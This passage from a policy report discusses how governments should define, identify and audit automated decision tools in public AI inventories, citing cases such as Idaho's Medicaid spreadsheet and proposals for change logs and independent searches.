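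A case from Idaho supports the broad definition. According to Richardson, a lawsuit revealed that a formula in an Excel spreadsheet had cut Medicaid benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some of them became sicker, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional. Most definitions of AI in use today would exclude that spreadsheet. EPIC's *What's in a Name*, a guide from a US privacy group, makes the general point that a simpler system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate.

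Critics of broad definitions worry that trivial entries will make important ones hard to find. Richardson would exempt some kinds of software after examining how agencies use them. Spam filters can be exempt because they do not inform government decisions. Accounting software needs a closer look, since some of it helps managers decide on layoffs or cuts to services. She opposes blanket exemptions because they encourage developers to redesign products to fit them. Her method takes time, but the American inventory already uses consolidated reporting to handle common tools with less work. An inventory can stay broad if most entries need only a few answers.

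Precise technical definitions become outdated as technology changes. Richardson notes that in the 1990s, US bills on human cloning described the procedures then available, whereas Canada chose broader terms that could cover later methods. Technical definitions can also be easy to avoid, since a lender could switch from Poretschkin's first scorecard to the handmade one and lose little accuracy.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, argues for more technical detail and criticises existing laws for describing how agents appear to behave instead of the mechanisms that control them, such as their access to tools and data. Those details would be more useful as questions on an inventory form than as a test for inclusion, because officials can revise a form every year.

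Sun and colleagues propose a similar division, in which the law sets a stable outer boundary and guidance that officials can update supplies the details. The US inventory already works this way. But an update can make the new total impossible to compare with the old one unless someone also records what changed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Lawmakers can base the list on what a tool does to people. Such a test would cover both the Idaho spreadsheet and a bank's regression score, and nobody could avoid it by changing technique. But it does not guarantee honest or well-informed answers. California's law uses such a test, and the first survey under it still found no tools to list.

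Legislators also have to say which effects count. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that legal scholars criticised Canada's failed AI bill for leaving "high impact systems" to be defined in later regulations. *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, advises state lawmakers to clearly define the particular systems of concern instead of using one definition for everything. A list of uses, such as Annex III of the AI Act, leaves officials less room for interpretation, but legislators have to keep it up to date.

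Requiring a reason for every exclusion has produced mixed results, as the Justice Department's repeated sentence showed. Still, the requirement made the repetition visible, which a bare label would not have done. Das and colleagues suggest that whenever an agency moves a use into or out of the high-impact category, it should give the old and new labels, the office responsible and the evidence considered, and say whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. It would be harder to meet that requirement with one stock sentence.

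Permanent identifiers take little effort to assign, but agencies have to use them. OMB already requires them, yet many entries in the 2025 file had none. Systems can also be hard to match between lists. The proposal for a German register that Peljto and colleagues used for their checklists notes that some AI applications appear on several German platforms under different names.

Someone also has to decide when a changed tool needs a new number. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight for about a month. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians consider it a different one. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But according to Ferrario, the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same, as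 when two airports use face-recognition systems from one vendor that differ mainly in speed.

Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same if they have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements equally well. This might help settle a dispute over certification, but it is too strict for an inventory, where a small fall in accuracy could give a tool a new number and separate it from its earlier records. An inventory number should stay with the use, even if the tool's performance changes. Das and colleagues recommend adding explicit links when an agency renames, merges, splits or moves a use.

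Das and colleagues could compare three years of US entries only because the earlier files were still available. They also want OMB to publish a log of changes to the questions and rules. The German proposal would go further and time-stamp every change, recording both when a fact was true and when someone entered it. Both dates matter for tools like ICE's translation program, which was in use long before its entry showed this.

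None of these measures would reveal a tool that nobody listed. Finding one requires an independent search, and there is good evidence that such searches work. Researchers and charities in Britain and Canada documented many tools before their governments described them in one place, and reporters knew about COMPAS in California's prisons before the state listed it. EPIC has catalogued automated decision systems in Washington, DC, using a broad definition to capture their full extent.

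Each way of searching misses something. Purchasing records can show tools that an agency bought, but not those its staff built or features that a supplier added in an update. Information requests depend on the agency's willingness to answer, and Canada's border agency refused to discuss its algorithm for finding guns in the mail. A software scan could find AI products on an agency's computers, including some that officials had forgotten, but it would not show which decisions depend on them. It would also miss the Idaho formula, because that file looks like any other spreadsheet. Scans have less of a track record than documents, which produced most of the discoveries in Canada and California.

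Independent searches could also measure how complete a list is. If inspectors search an agency's contracts and find 50 tools that meet the inventory's rules, 35 of them listed, then the inventory covers about 70% of the tools the agency buys. Contracts reveal little about tools built in-house, but the 70% figure is much better evidence of completeness than New York City's 100% compliance rate.
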